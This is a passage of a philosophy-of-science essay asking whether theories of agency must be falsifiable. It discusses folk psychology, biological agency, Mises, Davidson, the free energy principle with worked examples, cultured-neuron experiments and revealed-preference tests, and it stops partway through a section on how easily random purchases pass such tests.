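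Laudan had recently seen the harm that asking the other question could do. In 1982 a federal judge struck down an Arkansas law that required schools to give "creation science" equal treatment with evolution, partly on the grounds that it was not testable. Laudan agreed that schools should not teach creation science, but he thought the judge's reason was wrong. Creationists said that the earth is only a few thousand years old and that a flood once covered it. Geologists had tested both claims and found them false, which is a much better reason for keeping them out of a science class. The philosopher John Norton similarly argues, in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience*, that people use falsifiability as an easy substitute for the hard work of assessing evidence. He notes that a great deal of evidence supports the conservation of energy, even if nobody can express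 the strength of that evidence as a probability.

Laudan's question works well for specific claims about conduct, such as Freud's claim that repressed homosexuality causes paranoia, but less well for a new framework, which may have little evidence because nobody has yet built process theories from it. Laudan had addressed this in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) by distinguishing between accepting a body of theory and pursuing it. He argued that scientists should accept the body of theory that has solved the most problems, but may reasonably work on one that has solved fewer if it is solving them faster. So even on Laudan's view, scientists need something like Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating programmes to decide what to work on.

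Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, thinks that Popper's demand suits social science particularly badly. In Understanding Society's *Scientific rationality and anomaly*, he points out that sociologists rarely propose a single theory from which they deduce everything else. Most social outcomes have several causes, and sociologists can gather evidence for each cause separately. Suppose they start from the hypothesis that more babies die in poor neighbourhoods because poor families are badly nourished, then find poor, badly nourished neighbourhoods where few babies die. They keep the hypothesis and add others, for instance that prenatal care or the neighbourhood's religious make-up also matters. For Little, the important question is whether such changes let the research programme explain more.

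Little's strict falsificationist must reject any theory with a false consequence. This is not much like Popper's advice to social scientists, which was to blame their models first. But Little describes social research accurately, and his condition that changes must widen a theory's scope is necessary. With enough causes to choose from, a sociologist who already knows a neighbourhood's death rate can always explain it. Adding prenatal care improves the explanation only if it also holds elsewhere, so that among equally poor and badly nourished neighbourhoods, fewer babies die in those with good clinics. Piecemeal evidence also gives little support to a broad theory of agency. Good evidence that clinics save babies, or even that mothers attend them because they want healthy children, hardly bears on whether all human action comes from beliefs and desires.

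### Beliefs and desires as a research programme

In 1981 the philosopher Paul Churchland applied Lakatos's standard to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe, want, fear and intend. He argued that folk psychology is an empirical theory like any other, with its own laws. One such law is that, other things being equal, people will do something if they believe it is the only way to get what they want. Churchland thought it was a bad theory that had been stagnating or degenerating for at least two thousand years.

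Churchland argued that folk psychology explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, differences in intelligence, or how someone can hit a moving car with a snowball. He added that it has barely changed since the ancient Greeks, and that we are hardly better than Sophocles at explaining people in its terms. If anything, its scope has shrunk, since people once explained storms and rivers by the moods of gods and now use such explanations mainly for people and animals. It also fits poorly with neuroscience, which has no obvious place for beliefs. He concluded that a mature neuroscience would probably replace the concepts of belief and desire altogether, much as chemistry replaced the spirits of the alchemists.

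Terence Horgan and James Woodward answered him in their 1985 paper "Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay". They saw no reason why a theory of action should also explain sleep or the throwing of snowballs, any more than a theory of planetary orbits should explain earthquakes. They also disagreed that folk psychology had stood still. For example, people today explain each other's conduct by unconscious beliefs and motives far more readily than earlier generations did. Above all, psychologists have built new theories out of the everyday notions of belief and desire, and Horgan and Woodward thought that the success of those theories should count in folk psychology's favour. They also argued that beliefs could be real and cause actions even if no single kind of event in the brain corresponds neatly to each of them.

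Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance is a good example of a theory built this way. Festinger held that people find it unpleasant to notice a conflict between their beliefs and their conduct, and often change the belief to remove it. In a 1959 study, he and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. They predicted that the students paid $1 would remember the hour more fondly, contrary to what common sense suggests. They reasoned that $1, unlike $20, was not a good reason to lie, so these students would feel a conflict and reduce it by deciding that they had enjoyed the tasks. On a scale from −5 to 5, the $1 group rated the tasks at 1.35 on average and the $20 group at −0.05.

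This is the kind of surprising prediction that Lakatos wanted, and nobody could state it without mentioning beliefs. But it supports folk psychology less than it appears to, because the surprising part came from Festinger's added assumption about conflict. Without that assumption, folk psychology suggested the wrong answer. The evidence for the assumption is also mixed. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported the results of repeating a related experiment in dozens of laboratories. Students wrote essays against their own opinions. Under Festinger's assumption, those who felt free to refuse should have changed their opinions more than those who did not, but both groups changed them about equally.

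Churchland's charge of stagnation also depends on treating folk psychology as a research programme, when most people use it to get along with others rather than to make discoveries. A theory that nobody is trying to extend will not progress, whether it is true or false. Lakatos would also have compared folk psychology with a rival. In 1981 no neuroscientist could predict who would attend a meeting by looking at their brains, but anyone could predict it fairly well by asking people whether they intended to come. Churchland could reply that he was only predicting that a better rival would emerge. Until one does, his argument gives reasons to look for a replacement and to expect folk psychology to have limits, but not to give it up.

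### Organisms as agents

A more recent dispute concerns biologists who ascribe agency to every living thing, including bacteria and plants. Sultan, Moczek and Walsh (2021) argued that biologists who concentrate on genes leave gaps in their explanations of how organisms develop and how new traits arise. They proposed to fill these gaps by studying agency, by which they mean how organisms regulate themselves in response to the conditions they meet.

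In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) called agency a concept without a research programme. Their main argument is a dilemma about goals. If a bacterium's goals are just the outcomes that natural selection has fitted it to bring about, then biologists already study them under the name of adaptation. If its goals are something more, nobody can say how to identify them. Suppose a stem cell fails to turn into a muscle cell and dies. An observer could say that it failed to reach its goal, or that dying was its goal. Sultan and her colleagues define a goal as a state that a system reliably tends to reach or keep by making adaptive responses, but applying this definition requires deciding which responses are adaptive. Males of the Australian marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that their organs fail and they die soon after the breeding season. This looks self-destructive, and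 the only way to find out whether it is adaptive is to count their offspring, which means studying natural selection.

DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that agency adds nothing to explanations biologists already have. Someone who explains wound healing by the animal's goal of healing cannot predict when it will go wrong, as it does in tumours, while a biologist who knows which molecules start and stop each stage has some chance of doing so. They cite Lakatos and challenge defenders of the concept of agency to show concrete work that it can do better than existing explanations. They make an exception for humans, who can set themselves goals unrelated to reproduction and report what those goals are. Their argument therefore does not apply to most theories of human agency, though it makes those theories depend on how far people's reports can be trusted.

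Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, says that the critics have misunderstood agency, which is a phenomenon to explain, like photosynthesis, and not a theory that competes with natural selection. Nobody rejects the concept of photosynthesis because chemists can describe each reaction separately. He adds that adaptation predicts little by itself, since a hungry fox behaves adaptively whether it chases a hare or stays to guard its cubs. Ball is right that natural selection does not explain how a fox weighs its options, but he concedes most of what DiFrisco and Gawne wanted. If agency is only something to explain, its defenders still need a theory that explains it, and Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports that nothing like a proper theory exists yet. Sultan told the magazine that the widespread existence of agency is a testable hypothesis. Henry Potter,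 who also wants a science of agency, thought the best way forward was to find ways to measure its different dimensions.

The best answer to the challenge comes from researchers who say that the concept has already led to discoveries. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, treat groups of cells as agents that store goals, such as the shape of a limb, and solve problems to reach them. They describe experiments in which a simple signal caused cells to build an eye, and others in which a 24-hour treatment caused a leg to grow back over the next year and a half. They accept that chemistry underlies all of this, but claim that biologists who knew the chemistry did not find these effects, and that people found them by testing hypotheses that came from treating cells as agents.

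If that is true, it is evidence of the sort Lakatos asked for. But how researchers got their ideas is hard to check, and the main accounts come from people who hold the view. In the leg experiment, the researchers treated adult frogs with a mixture of five drugs, chosen partly for known effects such as reducing inflammation and scarring. A biologist who had never thought of cells as agents might have tried the same mixture. The evidence would be more convincing if people who treat cells as agents and people who don't predicted different results for the same experiment, and the first group were right.

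Levin and Resnik say that a framework's fruitfulness shows only over decades, which is Feyerabend's problem again. But they offer a quicker test: if a researcher can get a complicated result from a small and simple intervention, without managing each step, that suggests she has described the system at the right level. They also propose experiments to compare whether training a tissue with rewards works better than altering its genes. These proposals could fail, so the view is at least partly testable. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a position in between. They think goal-based explanations can be shorter than the alternatives and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but risk leaving things out.

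### Keeping theories that nobody can test

Some scientists are happy to keep a theory they regard as untestable. In March 2024 the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay discussed such theories online with David Barack, Cian O'Donnell and Stephanie Palmer, and The Transmitter published the exchange as *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?* Their examples included the free energy principle and the idea that the brain reasons by the rules of probability. O'Donnell thought such theories were tools for thinking about something too complicated to grasp directly. In his view, if a theory helps a researcher think of an experiment that reveals something about the brain, it was useful whether or not anyone could refute it. Barack said such theories also supply concepts for organising evidence, and that he didn't mind an untestable theory as long as it was joined to a part that makes testable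 predictions.

Barack's clearest example is expected utility theory. People's choices often depart from it, and by studying how, psychologists arrived at prospect theory, on which people weigh losses more heavily than gains, and at theories on which people rely on simple rules of thumb. So the framework was useful partly because it was wrong about people in ways that researchers could measure. But Barack also complained that most economists still work within it despite its failures.

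Lindsay asked how anyone could tell beforehand which of two untestable theories would lead to better research. Palmer suggested preferring the one that accounts for more of what we already know. This is a weak guide for theories of agency, since the complaint against them is that they account for everything. Palmer's own experience suggests a better one. She and her colleagues had calculated the most information that cells in the retina could send the brain about what will happen next, and found that real cells came close to that limit. After reviewers reacted with hostility, she checked whether a standard model of the same cells would also come close. It didn't, and the group then found the result much easier to publish. The original finding was only consistent with the idea that the retina is built for prediction, but the comparison showed that a familiar alternative could not explain it.

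By the end of the week the four had begun to call these ideas "frameworks" instead of theories. Lindsay then asked whether any unfalsifiable theories were left. Palmer answered that there are none if theories are testable by definition. The new name is useful if it reminds people to test the specific models they build and not the general idea, but it also makes it easy to excuse a bad idea from testing. O'Donnell had pointed out that researchers have a lot of freedom in getting from a general idea about the brain to a prediction about how far someone will move an arm. If they use that freedom to fit each result after seeing it, the fit doesn't support the general idea, whether they call it a theory or a framework.

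## The view that the core of a theory of agency is not open to refutation

Lindsay and her colleagues were willing to keep untestable theories that help researchers. Other theorists go further and hold that nobody could test the core of a theory of agency even in principle, because it defines what an action or an agent is. In chess, for example, a bishop moves only diagonally. A child who slides one straight up the board has either made a mistake or stopped playing chess, so she has not found an exception to the rule. Philosophers call such a rule constitutive, and a constitutive claim about agency states what counts as acting.

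Ludwig von Mises, Donald Davidson and Karl Friston each defended a version of the view that the core of a theory of agency is not open to refutation. Mises reflected on what acting is, Davidson asked how we come to ascribe beliefs and desires to anyone, and Friston used mathematics.

### Mises's action axiom

Ludwig von Mises based his economics on a general theory of human action that he called praxeology. It starts from the axiom that human beings act, meaning that they choose ends and use means to reach them. In *Human Action*, Mises (1949) compared the propositions of praxeology to those of logic and mathematics, and held that no experience could verify or falsify them. A peasant who wants a good harvest may perform a magic rite, go on a pilgrimage, light a candle to his patron saint or buy more fertiliser. Mises counts all four as actions because the peasant believes each will help.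 He does not count reflexes as actions, and according to Mises Daily, he treated flinching at a noise as part of the external conditions under which people act.

Mises, in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, called the axiom that people act as self-evident as the distinction between A and not-A. His follower Hans-Hermann Hoppe extended this case in *Economic Science and the Austrian Method*, arguing that anyone who denies that people act refutes the denial by making it, because trying to persuade somebody is an action. The psychologist Jan Smedslund has made a related claim about psychology, that its theorems are necessary truths.

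Hoppe's argument is sound but proves little. It shows that anyone who argues against the axiom is acting at that moment, but it doesn't show how much of human behavior is action. Someone who checks his phone a hundred times a day may have a purpose each time, or may no longer be able to stop himself. Mises counted a routine as action if the person could change it, but whether a particular person could change it is an empirical question.

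Mises had a good answer to the complaint that truths of this kind are empty. The concept of a right-angled triangle already contains Pythagoras's theorem, yet people learned something when they proved it. But a builder who wants to use the theorem has to measure two walls and check that they meet at a right angle. Similarly, an economist who wants to use praxeology has to find out what people want and how they think they can get it. Mises accepted this, and left it to historians to discover which ends people pursue. He also needed to assume that people would rather rest than work. He accepted that the concept of action does not imply this, since we can imagine a world in which work causes no discomfort, and he took the assumption from experience.

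Mises was wrong to think that experiments could not supply such facts. He believed nobody could change one condition of human action while keeping the others fixed. Festinger and Carlsmith came close to doing so ten years after *Human Action* appeared, when they varied only how much they paid students to lie.

Mises's followers disagree about where the axiom itself comes from. *Was Mises Right* notes that Murray Rothbard thought people could also learn it by broad observation, and that Israel Kirzner told a story in which Mises said it came from "experience". If so, the axiom is less like a theorem and more like the claim that people need sleep, which we believe because of what we have observed, even though nobody expects to see it refuted.

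### Davidson on rationality

Davidson arrived at his version after running experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* notes that much of his early work was in decision theory, which assumes that preferences are transitive: someone who prefers apples to bananas and bananas to cherries also prefers apples to cherries. In one experiment, which Davidson described in his 1974 essay "Psychology as Philosophy", people chose between every pair in a small set of options, in each of several sessions. The options were complicated enough that people could not remember their earlier choices, and they received no payoffs until the end, so they could not learn from the results. At first their choices were often intransitive. After six sessions of only making choices, they were all close to perfectly consistent.

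Davidson could not construct a formal theory that explained this, and he gave up experimental psychology. He concluded from his years of testing that decision theory has no implications for the world until a researcher decides how to connect preferences with observed choices. If someone chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, the researcher can conclude that her preferences are intransitive, that they changed between choices, or that she was careless. Davidson came to see transitivity as part of what we mean by preference, and compared it with length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first must be longer than the third. A carpenter whose measurements broke this rule would blame his tape or suppose that a rod had changed, because it is unclear what "longer" would mean without the rule. Patrick Suppes, who ran several of the experiments with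 Davidson, wrote more than twenty years later in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that the two now disagreed about psychology and about science in general.

Davidson's broader argument concerns interpretation. We find out what people believe and want by asking which beliefs and desires would make sense of what they say and do. Suppose a woman says her exam is tomorrow and sets an alarm for it, then throws the clock out of the window and starts packing for a month abroad. We can still interpret her if there are only a few such conflicts. But if everything she said and did clashed in this way, we would have no grounds for ascribing any particular belief to her, including the belief that her exam was tomorrow. Davidson concluded that we cannot ascribe beliefs and desires to someone without assuming that she is largely rational. So no anthropologist could discover a people who have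 beliefs and desires but are thoroughly irrational.

This leaves room for lapses. In one of Davidson's examples, a man lying in bed remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. We can recognise this as a lapse because most of what he does fits his judgements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Davidson also denied that there are strict deterministic laws for predicting mental events. An interpreter may always have to revise what he ascribes to a person when he learns more about her conduct.

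Davidson is more convincing about wholesale irrationality than about particular rules such as transitivity. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles in which each slightly bigger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. Some people took the bigger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, whose odds looked similar, but took the better odds when they compared the two ends of the series. Their choices formed a predictable cycle. It makes sense to call their preferences intransitive, partly because they were otherwise rational, in that they understood the gambles and wanted the money. Researchers can therefore test whether people follow the rule of transitivity, and some people break it.

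The requirement that people be largely rational is consistent with such findings only because "largely" is vague. Until someone specifies how much irrationality would be too much, the requirement may help us understand a person, but it does not rule out any particular experimental result.

### Surprisal and free energy

According to Friston's free energy principle, the brain minimises "surprise", a technical term for which many researchers prefer the word surprisal. It measures how improbable an observation is under some model of the world. The surprisal of an observation *o* is −ln *p*(*o*), the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. An observation that was certain has a surprisal of 0, and less probable observations have higher surprisal.

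Suppose the student hears a patter at her window, which we call observation *o*. Let *s* be the weather, either rain or no rain, which she can't see from her desk. In her model, the two are equally likely beforehand, and the probability of a patter is 0.8 if it is raining and 0.2 if it isn't, because a neighbour's sprinkler can also cause one. The total probability of a patter is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprisal is −ln 0.5, or 0.693.

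By Bayes' rule, the probability of rain given the patter is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Statisticians call these corrected probabilities the posterior and write them *p*(*s*|*o*). What the student actually believes about the weather may be different, and we can write it as *q*(*s*). The variational free energy *F* depends on both:

*F* = KL[*q*(*s*) || *p*(*s*|*o*)] − ln *p*(*o*)

The last term, −ln *p*(*o*), is the surprisal. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's actual beliefs are from the posterior. It is the sum of *q*(*s*) ln[*q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*|*o*)] over all states. The divergence is 0 if her beliefs match the posterior and positive if they don't, so free energy is never lower than surprisal.

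If the student ignores the patter and still gives rain a probability of 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223. Free energy is then 0.223 + 0.693 = 0.916. If she raises her probability of rain to 0.8, the divergence is zero and free energy falls to 0.693.

Free energy is useful because it can be calculated without knowing the posterior. It equals the average of ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*o*,*s*), weighted by *q*(*s*), where *p*(*o*,*s*) is the probability of the observation and the state together. Here *p*(*o*,*s*) is 0.4 for a patter with rain and 0.1 for a patter without it. If the student's beliefs are still at 0.5 each, the average is again 0.916. With two possible states this saves no work. But a brain that faces a vast number of possible states could not add up *p*(*o*,*s*) over all of them to find *p*(*o*). It could still improve its beliefs step by step by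 lowering free energy.

### From belief to action

The student can lower free energy to 0.693 by changing her mind, but no further, because a patter is as improbable as before. To lower it more, she has to act so that she observes things her model makes more probable. This is the idea behind active inference, which treats preferences as prior expectations. Suppose her model assigns a probability of 0.9 to finding herself at her desk this evening and 0.1 to finding herself at work. Being at her desk has a surprisal of 0.105 and being at work 2.303, so she studies.

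In full models, an agent that plans ahead minimises expected free energy, which depends on how far a plan's likely results differ from the preferred ones and on how uninformative the resulting observations would be. Such an agent may look out of the window before deciding whether to take an umbrella.

Now suppose the student goes to work after all. The modeller can swap the two probabilities, which makes going to work the less surprising outcome. If she goes on some days and not others, he can give her expectations that change from day to day. Nearly any behaviour minimises free energy under some set of priors, much as economists can find a utility function to fit almost any choices.

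An old objection shows how much the free energy principle depends on assumptions about what an agent expects. The objection is that if people minimised surprise, they would shut themselves in a dark, silent room. Defenders answer that people expect to eat, keep warm and move about, so a dark room would soon become very surprising. This is reasonable, but it relies on facts about people that are not part of the principle. A fish that spends its whole life in a dark cave would fit the principle equally well if we assumed it had different expectations.

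Researchers can avoid choosing priors to fit the result by finding independent evidence for them. People who look at a shaded disc that could be either a bump or a dent usually see it as if the light came from above. In 2004 Wendy Adams and colleagues shifted this expectation by letting people touch the objects, and the shift carried over to a different visual task. A modeller can measure a prior in one task and then use it, unchanged, to predict what people do in another.

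### What kind of claim the principle is

Many defenders of the free energy principle accept that no experiment could refute it, because they think it follows from what it is to be a distinct thing that lasts. Such a thing has a Markov blanket, a boundary of states through which all influence between inside and outside passes. A fish's skin and sense organs are a rough example. While the fish lasts, its internal states reflect something about the water, and a modeller can describe them as if they were estimating the water's state and lowering free energy. A fish on dry land is in a state so uncharacteristic of fish that it will not last long.

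In *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025) hold that a thing is stable because it persists, reversing the usual explanation that it persists because it is stable. They add that a thing can conform to the principle without literally making inferences, and they call the description a "useful explanatory fiction".

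The one remaining question of fact is whether the principle applies to a given system. The mathematics requires the system to have the right kind of boundary. Earlier versions also required it to settle into a steady pattern, which no animal that grows, ages and dies strictly does. Friston and his co-workers have since dropped this requirement in a version that describes a system's path through time. Evidence could show that the brain fails to meet one of the conditions, but that would limit where the principle applies without refuting it.

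The philosopher Jakob Hohwy defended the free energy principle in 2020 as an analysis of what it is for a self-organising system to exist. He holds that it rests on conceptual and mathematical reasons and serves to regulate process theories, which experiments can test. He compares it with Hamilton's principle in mechanics, which a physicist can use to predict how a ball will move only after specifying the forces on it.

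Hohwy is especially interested in how creatures learn without a teacher. If a child calls a sheep a dog, something must make this a mistake. Otherwise we could equally say that her concept covers both dogs and sheep, and that she was right. Hohwy thinks the principle provides the standard, because a system that minimises free energy approximates the conclusions that follow by Bayes' rule from its own model and input. A process theory that conforms to the principle can therefore explain how a creature corrects itself, which a theory that needs somebody else to label the animals does not.

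Another philosopher, Daniel Williams, objects that this kind of defence confuses two claims. The first is that we can redescribe anything that keeps itself in existence as minimising free energy. This may be a necessary truth, but it has no important implications for how the brain works. The second is that brains keep animals alive by actually minimising free energy. We would learn a lot about brains if this were true, but animals need not do this to exist, since they might stay alive in some other way. By analogy, a business that survives must, over the years, take in about as much money as it pays out. This is almost true by definition, and nobody could work out from it what the business sells or how it sets its prices.

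Williams is right that an analysis of existence cannot show how brains work. His objection also weakens Hohwy's more modest claim that the free energy principle regulates process theories. If everything that lasts conforms to the principle, then a creature that learns only from a teacher conforms too, and the principle cannot rule out any account of learning that could be true of a real animal. If it rules some out, it must include the assumption that animals approximate Bayes' rule using only their own input, which evidence could refute.

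### Whether the principle is useful

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes (2023) regards the principle as a tautology and asks whether it is a helpful one. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in the laws of physics to conserved quantities, is also pure mathematics, but physicists keep needing it. Proving that a lone molecule keeps its angular momentum without using the theorem would more or less require proving the theorem itself. Byrnes has not yet seen a concrete claim about how the brain works that the free energy principle makes easier to understand. He believes that the cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors, but that is a hypothesis that could be false, and it is much older than the principle.

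Byrnes's best example is a thermostat. In the language of active inference, a thermostat predicts that the room will stay at a constant temperature and switches on the heater to make the prediction come true. Suppose an engineer connects two thermostats to one heater so that it runs only when both switch it on. People can easily work out that the room may get cold near one of them if they think of thermostats as switches, but will find it much harder if they think of them as making predictions. Byrnes adds that describing thermostats as making predictions hides how they differ from a weather-forecasting computer, which really does make them.

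*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, published the same year, argues that the principle is valuable because it is a general framework. According to the reply, engineers can rely on their intuitions about systems they designed, but those intuitions are a very incomplete guide to messy human brains. Active inference also includes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get rewards, as a special case. This may appeal to mathematicians, but it doesn't help with testability, because a theory that includes another as a special case forbids less, as in Popper's example of ellipses, which include circles.

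The reply also concedes that the principle inspired active inference but that no one has convincingly derived active inference from it, because the principle does not explain where an agent's goals come from. If that is right, successful predictions from active inference would give the principle very little support.

In 2024 Byrnes added that people can want something without expecting it. A prisoner may long to be released but expect to die in his cell. This looks impossible if, as the reply claims, goals are just beliefs about the future. Modellers can solve the problem by giving his release two separate probabilities, a high one for what he prefers and a low one for what he predicts. But the probability representing his preference is then an expectation in name only, which makes it less impressive that the theory uses the same mathematics for wanting and believing.

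Other critics would give up the principle altogether. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory*, a 2025 preprint, calls for its "immediate retirement" as a scientific framework. It accuses supporters of treating every outcome as evidence for the principle and of never producing a new, testable prediction. Gomez-Marin's milder *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer* warns that researchers who try to understand everything in principle may not explain anything in practice. The preprint's complaint about evidence is fair, since a result that was bound to fit the principle cannot support it. Its claim about predictions is harder to defend, because researchers working with the principle have predicted how living neurons will learn.

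### Rat neurons in a dish

Isomura and Friston's *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (2018) examined whether the responses of neurons in a dish matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer. For a larger study, *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues grew cells from the cortex of rat embryos on a dish with 64 electrodes. They used 32 electrodes to deliver pulses that depended on two hidden sources, each randomly on or off at every step. Half of these electrodes followed source 1 with a probability of 75% and source 2 with a probability of 25%, and the other half did the reverse. To separate the sources, the neurons had to do something like telling apart two voices in a noisy room. The researchers delivered the same sequence of 256 patterns, one per second, in each of 100 sessions.

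During training, some neurons came to respond mainly to source 1 and others mainly to source 2. Drugs that made the cells more or less excitable disrupted this learning. Changing the prior probability that a source was on from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 disrupted learning in simulations too. For their main test, the researchers fitted a simple network model to the first ten sessions and used it to predict the remaining ninety. In 30 experiments, the average error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in session 100.

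These predictions could have failed, but they tested a process theory rather than the principle itself. Isomura and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who applies the principle to data has to commit to such a theory. Theirs described a single layer of neurons in two groups, with a specific rule for how connections strengthen and weaken. They then relied on a mathematical equivalence: any network whose activity and connections minimise the same cost function also counts as minimising free energy. A biologist who had never heard of the principle could have written down the same network and made the same predictions. If the predictions had failed, Friston could have kept the principle and tried a different network.

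The figure for the connections is also indirect, because the researchers could not observe the strengths and estimated them from the neurons' responses with the same kind of model that made the predictions. Because every session repeated the same stimuli, the support for their learning rule depends on how well other learning rules would have predicted the same responses. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a review from June 2025, nevertheless describes the study as the most direct evidence yet of such inference in cultured neurons.

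The study leaves out action, the most important part of a theory of agency, because nothing the neurons did affected the pulses they received. By contrast, in DishBrain, a 2022 experiment that the reply to Byrnes cites, Brett Kagan and colleagues let cultured neurons control the paddle in the video game *Pong*. The cells received unpredictable stimulation when the paddle missed the ball and predictable stimulation when it hit. The researchers reported apparent learning within five minutes of play, but not in control conditions.

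According to the reply, this result is arguably hard to make sense of without the free energy principle or active inference. But in 2001 Goded Shahaf and Shimon Marom had already reported that cultured neurons could learn to give a chosen response if the experimenters stopped stimulating them as soon as it appeared. Perhaps neurons in a dish keep changing their activity until a disturbance stops. Researchers could test this explanation against active inference by following each miss with stimulation that is strong but completely regular. If the cells avoid only what they cannot predict, they should learn to tolerate this stimulation, but if they avoid disturbance, they should still learn to hit the ball.

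### What the exemption costs

If no action could refute a claim, the claim is compatible with whatever a person does next, so it cannot predict what she will do. Any prediction has to come from auxiliary assumptions, and if it fails, the failure counts against those assumptions rather than the claim.

If a failed prediction counts only against the assumptions added to the core, a successful one should count only in favor of those assumptions. Suppose a theorist predicts that a student will study, but says that her going to work instead would not count against the principle that people pursue their goals. If the student does study, the theorist cannot treat that as evidence for the principle. The title of Isomura and colleagues' paper treats a successful prediction as evidence for the core when it presents their experiment as a validation of the free energy principle. A theorist can still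 defend an irrefutable core by pointing to the research it leads to, as O'Donnell did.

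## The view that testability comes in degrees that can be measured

Rational choice theory can be as hard to refute as any definition of action, because a theorist who puts no limits on people's preferences can fit it to anything they do. Suppose the student studies on the first, third and eighth of ten evenings and works on the other seven. The theorist can write a utility function that gives 1 to exactly that sequence and 0 to every other, so that the student has maximised her utility. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, ways to divide ten evenings between study and work, and the theorist can write such a function for each of them.

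In 2018 Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that an AI agent can maximise expected utility while doing anything at all. He was responding to arguments that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would certainly do better in at least one situation. Some people had concluded from these arguments that a very capable AI system would relentlessly pursue a goal. Shah's example is a utility function that assigns 1 to an action if the agent would take it after the history that led up to it, and 0 otherwise. An agent that only ever twitches maximises a function of this kind.

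The usual example of a dominated strategy is a trader who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If he pays a penny for each swap, three swaps can leave him with the fruit he started with and three pennies fewer. But AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, points out that much the same happens to airline passengers. Someone who buys a return ticket ends up at home with less money, and she doesn't mind, because she wanted the trip. If the trader's preferences can cover whole histories and not just final outcomes, he may have wanted the series of swaps.

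*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but adds that whether modelling something as a maximiser is a good idea is a separate question. It plainly isn't a good idea for the student's ten evenings, because the theorist has to list what she did each evening to write down her utility function. The function therefore only restates the record and doesn't help him predict what she will do on the eleventh.

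He can do much better by restricting what her utility may depend on. Suppose the shift pays a different amount each evening, and he assumes that she cares only about money and her chance of passing, that an evening's study always adds the same amount to that chance, and that passing is always worth the same to her. Then she must study whenever the shift pays less than some cut-off, so she can study on none of the ten evenings, the worst-paid one, the worst-paid two, and so on up to all ten. Only those 11 records fit his assumptions, and the other 1,013 would refute them. Someone who decided by tossing a coin each evening would fit them by luck about one time in 93.

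The theorist does not need to know where the cut-off is. He could not tell from a single choice whether the student cared little about passing or expected little from studying, but ten choices can show that no combination of the two would explain what she did. He can also now describe her conduct more briefly, by naming one of 11 cut-offs instead of one of 1,024 sequences. *Theory as data compression* (2026) develops the idea that a theory shortens the description of data. These gains depend on assumptions that may be wrong. A tired student learns less, so an evening's study probably does not always add the same amount.

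### What a shopper can't consistently buy

Economists have a more general test, which assumes only that a buyer's utility depends on how much she gets of each good, that she prefers more to less, and that her tastes stay the same between purchases. If she buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, economists say that she has revealed a preference for the first. Such preferences can form chains, so if she reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C, she has indirectly revealed one for A over C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if she has revealed a preference for A over C, directly or indirectly, she never buys C when A would have cost her less.

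Suppose a buyer has $10 to spend on fruit each day. On Monday, apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. On Tuesday, apples cost $2 and oranges $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. She spends the whole $10 each day, but each day's bundle would have cost only $8 at the other day's prices.

No utility function that increases in both goods fits these purchases. On Monday she bought 2 apples and 4 oranges when she could have had 6 apples and 2 oranges. She must therefore like Monday's bundle at least as much as 6 apples and 2 oranges, and so more than Tuesday's 4 apples and 2 oranges. On Tuesday she could have had Monday's bundle plus two more oranges, so by the same reasoning she must like Tuesday's bundle more than Monday's.

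In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a test of this kind is the only one needed. A buyer's purchases satisfy GARP if and only if they all maximise a single utility function that increases in every good. His theorem also implies that whenever such a function exists, there is one on which a mixture of two equally good bundles is at least as good as either. No list of purchases at fixed prices could therefore refute, on its own, the common textbook assumption that people like mixtures in this way.

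A defender can still explain away the fruit purchases by supposing, for example, that the buyer had a guest on Monday who loves oranges. Her utility then depends on the day as well as on the fruit. If it can vary by day without limit, she can have a new utility function for each purchase, and no purchases can violate GARP. The explanation is ad hoc unless there could be other evidence of the guest.

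### How easy it is to pass

Two days of shopping are also a very weak test. Suppose a buyer has no stable preferences and divides her $10 at random each day, with every share for apples equally likely. If she spends a share *s* on apples on Monday, she gets 10*s* apples and 5(1 − *s*) oranges. On Tuesday that bundle would cost 20*s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 + 15*s*, which is less than $10 if *s* is below 1/3. Similarly, Tuesday's bundle would have cost less than $10 on Monday if she spent less than a third of Tuesday's money on oranges. She violates GARP only if both happen, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9.

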